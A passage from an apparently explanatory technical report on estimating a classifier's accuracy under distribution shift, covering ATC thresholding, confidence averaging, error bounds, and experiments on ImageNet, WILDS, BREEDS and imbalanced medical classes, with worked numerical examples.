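For the other direction, suppose two different label distributions, $q(y \mid x)$ and $q'(y \mid x)$, are both consistent with the information given to the estimator. Consider the classifier that assigns each input the class whose probability under $q$ exceeds its probability under $q'$ by the most. Probabilities add up to one, so wherever $q$ and $q'$ differ, at least one class is more likely under $q$. This classifier is therefore more accurate if $q$ is true than if $q'$ is true. But the estimator gives the same estimate in both cases because its information is the same, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

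It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift (Corollary 1). A larger target sample doesn't help, because more unlabeled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution but can't determine which of the compatible label distributions produced the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true one.

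### One set of readings, two error rates

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two Gaussian classes, using general notation. The medical setting and numbers below are illustrative and don't come from their paper.

Suppose a blood test gives one reading per patient. The readings follow a bell curve with mean −1 for healthy patients and +1 for ill patients, both with variance 1. Half of the source patients are ill. At a new clinic, the readings follow a mixture of the same two bell curves, with 90% of the weight on the lower one.

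One explanation is label shift, where illness affects the readings as before but only 10% of the new patients are ill. Another is covariate shift, where the clinic sees more low readings for some other reason and a patient with reading $x$ is as likely to be ill as a source patient with that reading. This probability is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which averages 28% over the new readings. Both explanations give the same distribution of readings, but they give different error rates for most classifiers.

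| Classifier | Error under label shift | Error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| "Ill" if the reading is above 1 | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| "Ill" if the reading is above 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Always "ill" | 90.0% | 72.0% |

For the classifier that always answers "healthy", an estimator that reports 10% is 18 points off under covariate shift. A compromise of 19% is 9 points off under either kind of shift. The clinic also can't tell which classifier to prefer, because a cut at 1 is better than a cut at 0 under label shift but worse under covariate shift.

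The cut at 0 has the same error under both explanations, although Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier. To see why there are exceptions, let $\phi_h$ and $\phi_i$ be the densities of healthy and ill readings, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the shares of the healthy curve in the source and target mixtures. At a reading $x$, label shift implies more healthy patients than covariate shift does, by $(\beta-\alpha)\,\phi_h\phi_i/p_S$, and fewer ill patients by the same amount. This makes "ill" a worse answer at that reading and "healthy" a better one. Adding up over all readings gives

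$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{label}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{cov}} = (\beta-\alpha)\left[\int_{f=\text{ill}} \frac{\phi_h\phi_i}{p_S}\,dx - \int_{f=\text{healthy}} \frac{\phi_h\phi_i}{p_S}\,dx\right].$$

The integrand measures how much the two classes overlap at each reading. The errors are equal when the classifier answers "ill" on exactly half of the total overlap, which a cut at 0 does here by symmetry. The second term of equation (10) in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign, so the two parts add instead of canceling. The mistake is still in the latest version, from October 2022. It doesn't affect the corollary, which needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

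### What a single classifier requires

Proposition 1 is about estimators that must work for every classifier, but a user usually has only one. That classifier's accuracy is a single average, and different label distributions can give the same average. In the blood test example, if the clinic knew that one of the two explanations was true, it could know the error of the cut at 0 without knowing whether 10% or 28% of its patients are ill.

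Two later papers estimate such averages directly. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) considers source data in which only some examples have labels, as when a bank learns about repayment only for the loans it approved. It shows that a model's target risk is its expected loss at each input, averaged over target inputs. The result requires covariate shift and enough overlap between source and target. Among source examples with the same inputs, which ones have labels must also be random, and every kind of input must have some chance of a label.

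Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, reduce the problem further, to estimating the target average of any bounded function from its values on source examples and a set of unlabeled target inputs. They also prove how many samples their algorithms need. If each input has only one possible label, then whether the classifier is right on an input is such a function, with value 0 or 1, and its average is the accuracy. Both papers reduce how much an estimator has to learn, but they still assume covariate shift.

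Other researchers look for weaker assumptions that still determine the whole target distribution. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes sparse joint shift, in which the joint distribution of the labels and a few features may change, but the distribution of the other features given these stays the same. The number of shifting features must be small, because if all the features can shift, the assumption allows any shift.

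The result also requires linear independence, which the paper proves is necessary. Label shift gives a simple example of how estimation can fail without it. Suppose there are three classes, and the inputs of the third are distributed as an equal mixture of the first two. A target containing only the third class then has the same input distribution as a target split evenly between the first two. A classifier that always answers "first class" is 0% accurate on the first target and 50% accurate on the second.

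*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also requires linearly independent classes, and every source class must still occur in the target. But it allows some change in the inputs within each class.

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) studies shifts that multiply the source distribution by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label. Covariate shift and label shift are the special cases in which one factor is constant. The paper finds that such shifts are not much more general than these two special cases, but that unlabeled target data no longer determine the target distribution. In the blood test example, both explanations of the new readings are factorizable shifts, and the readings alone can't show which is correct.

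### The guarantee on the source

ATC needs no assumption about shift when the new data come from the source distribution. The only question is how far a threshold fitted on a finite sample can be from the right one. Proposition 2 of Garg and colleagues answers it. Let $\hat{t}$ be the threshold fitted on $n$ labeled source examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\Pr_{x \sim S}[s(f(x)) < \hat{t}\,] - \mathrm{Err}_S\right| \leq 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

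The factor of 2 comes from two sampling errors. The model's measured error rate differs from its true error rate, and the share of sampled scores below the threshold differs from the share in the whole distribution. Because the same sample determines the threshold, the bound on the second difference has to hold for all thresholds at once. In the sample, the error rate equals the share of scores below the threshold, apart from ties and rounding, so the true error rate and the share in the whole distribution differ by at most the sum of the two sampling errors.

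With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4.2 points for 5,000 source examples and 3.0 points for 10,000. The bound holds for any classifier and any score without ties, including a random score unrelated to the input. Proposition 2 therefore confirms that the fit works but gives no reason to expect a good estimate after a shift.

### A feature that stops being reliable

For shifted data, Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a model with two features. One feature, called invariant, always indicates the correct class. The other, called spurious, usually agrees with the class, but how often it does can change between source and target. In photographs of cows and camels, for example, the animal's shape would be the invariant feature and the background the spurious one. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but a new collection may have many more cows on sand.

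In the model, the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ has the same sign as $y$, and its size varies within a fixed range. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ equals $y$ for the majority of source examples and $-y$ for the minority. A linear classifier predicts the sign of

$$w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\,x_{\text{sp}}.$$

The absolute value of this sum is the margin. Confidence rises with the margin, so both rank examples in the same order and give the same ATC estimate.

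Theorem 3 covers every such classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > 0$. If only the size of the minority changes between source and target, ATC's estimate converges to the true target accuracy as the samples grow.

An example shows how the proof works, again with numbers that are not from the paper. Suppose the size of $x_{\text{inv}}$ is uniform between 0.1 and 1.1, the weights are 1 and 0.3, and the minority is 10% of the source.

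1. The classifier makes errors only in the minority. For majority examples both features point to the correct class, so the prediction is right and the margin is at least $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$. For minority examples the spurious feature pulls the other way, and the prediction is wrong if the invariant feature is smaller than 0.3. This is the case for 20% of the minority, so the source error is 2%.
2. The threshold lies below every majority margin. All errors have margins of at most $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so at least 2% of source examples score below 0.2. The fit has reached its 2% before it gets to any majority example.
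3. The threshold is therefore the margin that leaves 20% of the minority below it. Minority examples have a margin below 0.1 when the invariant feature is between 0.2 and 0.4, which is 20% of its range, so the threshold is 0.1.
4. On the target, both the true error and the estimated error are 20% of the minority, whatever its size. If the minority grows to 50%, both are 10%.

The estimate is right because there are as many confident errors as unconfident successes, even though the low-scoring examples are not exactly the misclassified ones. Half of the errors have an invariant feature between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives them margins above 0.1 and makes them confident errors. They make up 10% of the minority. Another 10% of the minority, with an invariant feature between 0.3 and 0.4, are unconfident successes. The majority contains neither. Because the two are balanced within each group, the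 estimate stays right however the proportions of the groups change.

The same argument applies outside this model. If a population consists of several groups, the shift changes only their proportions, and one threshold balances the two kinds of mistake within every group, ATC is exact for every mixture. Fitting the threshold guarantees only that the balance holds overall. An excess of confident errors in one group can offset an excess of unconfident successes in another, and the estimate is then biased when the proportions change. This cannot happen in the setting of Theorem 3 because one of its two groups has no mistakes of either kind.

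Averaging does slightly worse here. If temperature scaling first makes the mean source confidence match the source accuracy of 98%, AC and DoC both estimate about 92% accuracy on the target with a 50% minority, where the true accuracy is 90%.

With finite samples, the growth of the minority magnifies errors in the threshold. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the minority's shares of source and target. If the threshold leaves slightly too many source examples below it, all the extra examples come from the minority, so the excess on the target is $\pi_T/\pi_S$ times as large. As long as the threshold stays below the majority's margins, Proposition 2 then gives

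$$\left|\Pr_{x \sim T}[s(f(x)) < \hat{t}\,] - \mathrm{Err}_T\right| \leq \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_S} \cdot 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

(The paper's proof drops the factor of 2 at this step, but its Proposition 2 keeps it.) With 10,000 source examples and a minority that grows from 10% to 50%, the bound is about 15 points. This is very cautious, because the fit's standard error is only about 0.14 points on the source and 0.7 points on the target. Only the 2% of source examples on the wrong side of the threshold contribute to that error.

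The source must contain some minority examples. If it has none, the classifier makes no source errors and the threshold falls below every score. ATC then estimates 100% accuracy even on a target with many minority examples, a fifth of which the classifier gets wrong.

### When the range shrinks

Theorem 3 assumes that the invariant feature has the same distribution on source and target. Garg and colleagues warn that ATC can fail if the range of this feature shrinks. This might happen with the photographs if the animals in the new collection are all far away or partly hidden, which makes their shapes harder to recognize.

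The warning needs a qualification, as the numerical example shows. If the target has a 50% minority and the invariant feature still starts at 0.1 but ends earlier than before, the threshold remains 0.1 because it depends only on the source.

| Largest size of the invariant feature | True error | ATC's estimate of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (as on the source) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 20% |
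| 0.4 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.35 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% |

The upper end of the range can drop from 1.1 to 0.4, removing more than two thirds of the range, without biasing the estimate. Confident errors occur between 0.1 and 0.2, and unconfident successes between 0.3 and 0.4. These intervals have equal length, so the two kinds of prediction remain equally common as long as the range includes both. Once the range ends below 0.4, it cuts off unconfident successes but no confident errors. When it ends at 0.2, every minority prediction is a confident error, and ATC estimates an error rate of zero although half of the predictions are wrong.

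So the distribution of the invariant feature doesn't have to stay the same for ATC to be exact. In this example, ATC is exact whenever the target has as many minority examples with sizes between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.3 and 0.4. This condition is much weaker than the theorem's assumption, but a user can't check it without knowing which examples belong to the minority.

The estimate also moves in the wrong direction. As the range shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the true error rises from 33% to 50% while the estimated error falls from 33% to zero, so a user who relied only on ATC would conclude that the model was improving.

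A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not necessarily help here, because every target input lies within the range of the source. The target inputs come from a part of that range where the source had few examples and the classifier was already wrong with high confidence. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring alongside any confidence-based estimator, because models can't be expected to give accurate confidences for inputs unlike those they were trained on.

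Importance reweighting would work here. The sign of the invariant feature determines the class on both source and target, so this is pure covariate shift, and the source covers every target input. When the range ends at 0.2, the right weights count each remaining minority example 50 times. The classifier gets all of these wrong, so the weighted error is 50%, which matches the true error. The source data therefore contain enough information to estimate the error, but ATC reduces them to one threshold. Reweighting needs reliable weights, though, and only about 1% of source examples would have to represent half of the target.

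### Calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary

AC has a simpler guarantee than ATC. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the target, AC is unbiased (its average over repeated samples equals the true accuracy) and consistent (it converges to the true accuracy as the sample grows). They also show that the variance of the estimate is at most $1/(4m)$ for $m$ independent target examples, so the standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 examples and 2.2 with 500.

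This assumption concerns one model's confidences on the target, so it doesn't have to determine every label probability. But it is still strong. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on the source often lose their calibration on the target, even under covariate shift.

ATC can be wrong even when AC is right, although both use the same confidences and ATC also fits them to source labels. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on both source and target, and its source confidences are uniform between 0.5 and 1. Its source accuracy is then 75%, so ATC sets the threshold at 0.625, which leaves a quarter of the source scores below it. Comparing two possible targets shows how ATC can fail for this model.

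| Target confidences | True accuracy | AC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.75 to 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 0.75 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

On the easier target, all scores are above the threshold, so there are no correct predictions below it to offset the 12.5% of predictions that are wrong. ATC therefore overestimates accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. On the harder target, it underestimates accuracy by the same amount.

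ATC exaggerates the change in both cases because an example switches between counting as correct and incorrect only when its confidence crosses the threshold, however small or large the change in confidence. These distortions can cancel across a dataset, but calibration doesn't ensure this.

Kivimäki and colleagues observed the same bias in a simulation. They drew confidences from a mixture of high, middling and low scores, and made each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, so the model was calibrated by construction. In the shifted data, the share of the high-scoring component fell from 90% to 80%. AC matched the true accuracy on average, while ATC increasingly underestimated it as they mixed in more shifted data. The parameters of their mixture imply that the full shift lowers the true accuracy by about 6 points, to 83.9%, and the share of confidences above the threshold,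 which is ATC's estimate, by about 9 points, to about 80.7%.

They found larger errors with trained models on simulated data. In one experiment, they increased the share of inputs close to a straight boundary between two classes, where labels are hard to predict. The accuracy of a classifier built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fell from 91.7% to 88.6%. Its confidences differed from its accuracy by only 0.9 points on average. On batches of 500 examples, AC's mean error was 1.1 points and ATC's was 6.1. The true change in accuracy was 3.1 points, so assuming no change would have been more accurate than using ATC. Kivimäki and colleagues consider an estimator unusable when that happens.

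Calibration isn't necessary for ATC either. An order-preserving change to the confidences can make a calibrated model badly overconfident. This makes AC wrong but doesn't affect ATC, by the Ordering Lemma of Maaz and colleagues. For example, multiplying both weights of the linear classifier in Theorem 3 by 100 pushes nearly all of its confidences close to 1 without changing its predictions, and ATC remains exact.

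### Bounds instead of estimates

Later theoretical work has not extended Theorem 3 to a general guarantee for ATC. Kivimäki and colleagues observe that the guarantees for such methods, where they exist, depend on very specific assumptions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still called ATC a heuristic, though an effective one. Other researchers have sought upper or lower bounds on the error, which may require weaker assumptions than an exact estimate.

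The classical bounds, which Maaz and colleagues trace to papers by Ben-David and colleagues from 2010, have the form

$$\mathrm{Err}_T \leq \mathrm{Err}_S + d(S, T) + \lambda.$$

Here $d(S,T)$ measures how different the source and target inputs are, and $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of the permitted kind could achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, no such classifier suits both distributions, and good performance on the source reveals little about performance on the target. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that $\lambda$ generally can't be estimated without target labels. In the example with two features, $\lambda$ is zero because a classifier that uses only the invariant feature is always right, but the unlabeled data don't reveal this.

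*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the unknown term with one that a user can approximate. The method trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy $\Delta(f, h')$ is the rate at which the model $f$ and the critic $h'$ disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If the true labels took the place of the critic, this difference would be exactly the rise in the model's error:

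$$\mathrm{Err}_T = \mathrm{Err}_S + \Delta(f, y^*),$$

where $y^*$ stands for the true labels. The method assumes that the worst critic has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels. Then the source error plus the critic's discrepancy is an upper bound on the target error. The assumption is plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make this particular model fail, whereas the critic's training has exactly that aim. It is still an assumption about target labels, which explains the "almost" in the title. The search for the worst critic is also only approximate in practice.

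In the example with a 50% minority and an unchanged range, the worst linear critic uses only the spurious feature. It agrees with the model on the whole majority and disagrees on the 80% of the minority that the model gets right. Its discrepancy is 32 points, so the bound is $2 + 32 = 34\%$. This is loose, since the true error is 10%, which ATC estimates exactly. When the range ends at 0.2, the bound is 91% and the true error is 50%. The bound is loose again, but it indicates a serious problem, while ATC estimates an error of zero.

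Lu and colleagues instead give a lower bound on the error. The true error on the target is at least as large as the pseudo-label shift, the gap between the distribution of classes the model predicts there and the true distribution. If a model labels 90% of patches as tumor and only 50% contain tumor, at least 40% of its predictions must be wrong.

Users don't know the true class proportions on the target, so Lu and colleagues assume that they are the same as on the source. Their estimator, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), matches the model's target probabilities to labels in those proportions and calculates the smallest possible average distance between them. AC's estimated error is the average distance to the classes the model predicted, which are the nearest labels, so it is never higher than COT's. By the triangle inequality, the two distances add up to at least the pseudo-label shift,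 so COT's estimated error must be at least half of that shift. In the tumor example, COT's estimated error would be at least 20% however overconfident the model was, while AC's could be close to zero.

COT's guarantee protects only against errors that distort the overall class proportions. In the two-feature example, the model mistakes as many cows for camels as camels for cows, so its predicted proportions are correct even when the range ends at 0.2 and half of its predictions are wrong. The pseudo-label shift is then zero, and the guarantee gives no protection.

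## The 2022 tests against averaging confidences

No theorem shows that ATC works on real photographs or texts, so the evidence for this comes from experiments. Garg and colleagues reported the first large set of experiments in the paper that introduced ATC, which the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted in 2022. They measured how far ATC's estimates were from the true accuracy and whether AC, DoC or two-model disagreement came closer.

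### Datasets, models and the size of an error

Each classifier was trained on one source dataset. Garg and colleagues then applied it to several target datasets. They had the labels for these target datasets but did not use them to estimate accuracy.

| Source data | Task | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Sort small color photographs into 10 or 100 classes | Corrupted copies; for CIFAR-10, also newly gathered photographs |
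| ImageNet | Sort photographs into up to 1,000 classes | Corrupted copies; newly gathered photographs |
| Four *WILDS* datasets | Identify land use from satellites, genetic treatments of cells, star ratings of reviews, toxic comments | Other years and regions, new laboratory batches, new reviewers, comments about particular groups of people |
| MNIST | Read handwritten digits | Digits from other collections |
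| BREEDS | Sort ImageNet photographs into 13 to 30 broad classes | Subtypes of each class that were absent from training |

The corrupted copies have synthetic shifts, which a program creates by adding noise, blur and similar damage to the source images at five levels of severity. The other target data have natural shifts, which come from how people collected the data.

Garg and colleagues used DenseNet121 or ResNet50 for most of the image classifiers and DistilBERT for text. They trained each classifier with four random seeds, averaged the results, and ran the confidence-based estimators with and without temperature scaling. They measured estimation error as mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points.

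If an estimator predicts 90% accuracy on a batch of 1,000 scans, the user expects 100 wrong answers. If that estimate is off by 4 points, the real number is 60 or 140. With an error of that size, the user can still detect a drop like the 23 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, but not a drop of two points.

The MAE is also an average, so it can hide a large error on a single dataset. An estimator that misses by 1 point on nine datasets and by 31 on the tenth has an MAE of 4 points. The MAE also treats overestimates and underestimates the same, although deploying a bad classifier because the estimate was too high usually does more harm than holding back a good one because the estimate was too low.

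### The gain over average confidence

The table compares AC with ATC on five of the shifts. Both use temperature scaling, and ATC uses negative entropy as its score. The classifier is DistilBERT for the reviews and DenseNet121 for everything else.

| Source data and shift | AC's error | ATC's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 3.87 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
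| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 4.89 | 1.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 1.59 | 1.5 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 4.84 | 4.47 | 1.1 |

ATC had the lower error in every row, but by widely varying amounts. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, its error was 8 points lower than AC's, a difference that could easily change a decision about whether to use a classifier. On Amazon reviews, the difference was 0.8 points, which few users would notice because AC was already accurate there. On RxRx1, where the classifier identifies genetic treatments from microscope images of cells, the two methods were about equally good.

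The 0.80 points on ImageNet's natural shifts is the most impressive figure, but it covers one of the narrowest ranges of shift. The target photographs came from ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the original test set's procedure, so the classes, kind of photograph and labeling method stayed nearly the same. Guillory and colleagues had used a wider range of natural shifts, including sketches and artistic renditions, and an estimator that does very well on ImageNetV2 can still do poorly on those.

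Garg and colleagues claim in their abstract that ATC estimates target performance 2–4 times more accurately than earlier methods, though in the version on Google's research website the figure is "up to" 2–3 times. The 2–4 range is a reasonable summary of these experiments, since over the five rows AC's mean error is 6.7 points and ATC's is 3.1, a ratio of 2.2. But it is a poor forecast for any one dataset, because the ratio is between two and four only for the CIFAR-10 corruptions. It is far higher in one row and below two in the other three.

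Adding DoC to the comparison changes little, because it is nearly the same as AC after temperature scaling, and their errors were similar in these five rows. Adding two-model disagreement matters more. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, disagreement was more accurate than AC but less accurate than ATC, so ATC's advantage over its best rival there was smaller than the ratio of 3.1 suggests. On Amazon reviews, disagreement did much worse than AC. A likely reason is that both copies of the classifier started from the same pretrained language model and so made many of the same mistakes, which this method can't detect.

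### Two exceptions

Temperature scaling usually helps AC, because AC uses each confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct. Its effect on ATC is less predictable. On the ImageNet corruptions, ATC's error was 2.61 points without temperature scaling and 4.89 with it. With a thousand classes, a new temperature can reorder the examples and so change ATC's estimate.

Without scaling, ATC would have been 3.3 times as accurate as scaled AC on this shift instead of 1.7 times. But a user can't tell from the available data whether to scale, because both versions match the source accuracy and finding out which is closer on the target requires target labels. Better calibration on the source therefore isn't enough reason to expect a better ATC estimate.

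The other exception is RxRx1 with ResNet50, where AC's error was 5.21 points and ATC's was 5.63. With DenseNet121, ATC had the lower error by about the same margin, so across the two networks thresholding did not improve on averaging for these images.

### New subtypes of familiar classes

ATC's errors were much larger when the target contained kinds of objects that the classifier had never seen. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) designed tests of this situation in *BREEDS*. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broad classes such as "bear" or "dwelling" and treated the original classes as subtypes. They then randomly assigned half of each broad class's subtypes to the source and the other half to the target. The classifier names only the broad class, so its task stays the same even though the source and target share no subtypes.

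| Task | Broad classes | Source subtypes per class | Example: source subtypes | Example: target subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 | Furniture: wardrobe, four-poster, folding chair and seven others | Throne, crib, park bench and seven others |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 | Building: bookshop, castle, mosque, butcher shop | Grocery store, toyshop, palace, beacon |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 | Bear: sloth bear, American black bear | Polar bear, brown bear |
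| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 2 | Dwelling: palace, monastery | Mobile home, yurt |

ImageNet's hierarchy groups objects by word meaning, so it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", for example, although they look nothing alike. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged it by hand to group objects by appearance.

They also checked whether the new subtypes were recognizable. Annotators saw example images from two unnamed broad classes and sorted new images between them. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the fall was within the margin of error. The accuracy of standard networks dropped by more than 30% in most cases. Most of that loss can't come from the classes being meaningless, because people could still sort the images without knowing the class names.

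Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on these tasks with DenseNet121. The table gives the results for new subtypes on the tasks where ATC's error was smallest and largest, again after temperature scaling and with negative entropy as ATC's score.

| Task, new subtypes | AC's error | ATC's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 21.64 | 6.63 | 3.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.87 | 18.26 | 1.6 |

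ATC was again more accurate than AC, by a wide margin on Entity-13, but an error of 18 points is too large for most purposes. If an estimate of 70% is 18 points too high, the true accuracy is 52%, and the classifier misclassifies 480 of every 1,000 images instead of the expected 300. These target sets included corrupted images as well as clean ones, so the new subtypes are not the only possible cause of the errors in the estimates.

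### Why unfamiliar subtypes upset the balance

When accuracy falls, confident errors and unconfident correct predictions stay equal in number only if enough predictions drop below the threshold. Unfamiliar subtypes cause many errors but lower confidence far too little for this to happen.

*BREEDS* measures only accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) also measures confidence, using five kinds of network. On Living-17 and Nonliving-26, accuracy was 29 to 39 points lower for unseen subtypes than for seen ones, but mean confidence was only 7 to 16 points lower. The paper does not test ATC, but its figures can be used to work out what would happen to ATC's balance.

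ResNet-50's accuracy on Nonliving-26 fell from 84.0% on seen subtypes to 45.3% on unseen ones. Out of 1,000 images of seen subtypes, the network gets 840 right, so the threshold must leave 160 images below it. Suppose 50 of the 160 wrong predictions are confident errors, so that there are also 50 unconfident successes. (The 50 is an assumption, since Su and colleagues did not fit a threshold.) Suppose also that right and wrong predictions on unseen subtypes each exceed the threshold as often as they do on seen subtypes.

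| | Right, above | Right, below | Wrong, above | Wrong, below | True accuracy | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen subtypes | 790 | 50 | 50 | 110 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Unseen subtypes | 426 | 27 | 171 | 376 | 45.3% | 59.7% |

Because the classifier gets many more images wrong and fewer right, confident errors more than triple and unconfident successes fall by almost half. Confident errors now outnumber unconfident successes by 144 images, so ATC overestimates accuracy by 14.4 points.

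Su and colleagues corrupted the images of seen subtypes with blur or noise until ResNet-50 had lost as much accuracy as it lost on unseen subtypes. They then compared how much its confidence fell in the two cases.

| Task | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | about 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | about 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |

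A corrupted image lacks some of the detail that the network relies on, so the network becomes less certain about every class. But a photograph of a yurt is as sharp as any in the training set. If the network has learned "dwelling" only from palaces and monasteries, the yurt's shape and surroundings may resemble some other class, and the network can make that mistake without the drop in confidence that a corrupted image causes. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) had already described how a deep network confidently misclassified ages, breeds and species absent from training.

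Su and colleagues found their most extreme case in a larger ImageNet task with 25 broad classes. The network recognized 96.0% of new images of the three kinds of big cat it had seen in training, but only 5.3% of images of other big cats. On those other cats, its confidence and accuracy differed by 81 points on average.

Unseen subtypes also weaken the ranking on which ATC depends. On Nonliving-26, a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time for seen subtypes and 76% for unseen ones. Lower scores for right predictions add unconfident successes, and higher scores for wrong predictions add confident errors. If both groups grow equally, ATC's estimate doesn't change, so a weaker ranking doesn't by itself push the estimate in one direction. But it does make the estimate depend on two larger groups of misplaced predictions canceling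 out.

Entity-13 has ten training subtypes per class and Nonliving-26 has two, which helps explain why ATC did so much better on Entity-13. In the task with 25 broad classes, Su and colleagues found that overconfidence on unseen subtypes was greatest for classes with few subtypes in training. The network was trained on 117 kinds of dog, and it remained 96.0% accurate and well calibrated on new ones. To separate variety from the amount of data, they trained further networks with one to four subtypes per class and a fixed number of images. With one subtype per class, calibration error was 31 points higher on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. With four, it was 23 points higher. Entity-13 and Nonliving-26 also differ in the number and breadth of their classes, so variety is probably only part of the explanation.

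Recalibrating on source data doesn't solve the problem. For ResNet-50 on Nonliving-26, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on unseen subtypes from 26.5 to 18.7 points, compared with 1.6 on seen ones. Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature to the unseen subtypes, using labels that a real user would not have. This reduced the calibration error to 2–5 points, which would make AC fairly accurate. Fitting the temperature this way would not necessarily help ATC, because ATC depends only on the order of the scores.

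Users also get little warning that an image belongs to an unseen subtype. Su and colleagues tried to detect such images by the classifier's low confidence. With a cut-off that flagged 5% of images of seen subtypes, they caught only 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes on the three ImageNet-based tasks. Using the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training classes worked no better than chance. Training a network only to recognize "dwelling" does not teach it to distinguish kinds of dwelling, so the features of a new kind can resemble those of the kinds it was trained on. Pretraining on ImageNet's thousand original classes made unseen subtypes easier to detect and reduced the overconfidence, but did not remove it.

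### Against a rival with labeled shifts

Garg and colleagues also compared ATC with fitted DoC, the regression version by Guillory and colleagues, on the four BREEDS tasks. This time, ATC used confidence as its score. Fitted DoC has information that ATC lacks, because its regression uses labeled examples of other shifts.

ATC had the lower error on three of the four tasks, even though it used no labeled shifts. On Nonliving-26, fitted DoC was more accurate, with an error of 18.13 points against ATC's 19.37. With negative entropy, ATC's error there was 18.26 points, almost the same as DoC's. Neither method's estimate was reliable on the hardest task.

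Measurements by Su and colleagues suggest why labeled shifts may not help much here. On Living-17, ResNet-50 lost about 1.7 points of accuracy for each point of confidence it lost on corrupted images. A regression fitted to those images would predict a 15-point fall in accuracy from the 8.9-point fall in confidence on unseen subtypes, when the real fall was 32 points. On Nonliving-26 it would predict a 27-point fall, when the real one was 39. The regression could learn the steeper rate only from labeled examples of similar shifts, such as other subtypes kept out of training.

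## Imbalanced classes and one threshold per class

Every broad class in a BREEDS task has the same number of subtypes, so no class is rare. Medical data are rarely this balanced. In HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images, 67% show ordinary moles and 1% show dermatofibromas, a harmless growth. On data like these, ATC's threshold can give the right overall accuracy but the wrong accuracy for every class.

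### Right overall, wrong for each class

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions on validation data. It predicts the common class A 900 times and is right 95% of the time. It predicts the rare class B 100 times and is right 60% of the time. That makes 45 + 40 = 85 errors, so ATC sets its threshold so that 85 predictions fall below it. Suppose 15 of these are predictions of A and 70 are predictions of B.

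| Predicted class | Predictions | Right | Above the threshold | True accuracy | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 885 | 95% | 98.3% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 915 | 915 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The total is right only because an overestimate for A cancels an underestimate for B. Confident errors outnumber unconfident successes by 30 among the predictions of A, and unconfident successes outnumber confident errors by 30 among the predictions of B.

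Suppose that the model predicts A and B equally often on the target, and that accuracy and scores within each predicted class stay the same. The true accuracy is 77.5%, the average of 95% and 60%. ATC's estimate is 64.2%, the average of 98.3% and 30%, which is 13.3 points too low. This error is only slightly smaller than the 14-point overestimate from assuming that accuracy is still 91.5%.

A separate threshold for each predicted class solves the problem in this example. The 45 lowest-scoring predictions of A fall below A's threshold, and the 40 lowest-scoring predictions of B fall below B's. ATC then estimates an accuracy of 95% for predictions of A, 60% for predictions of B, and 77.5% for the target as a whole.

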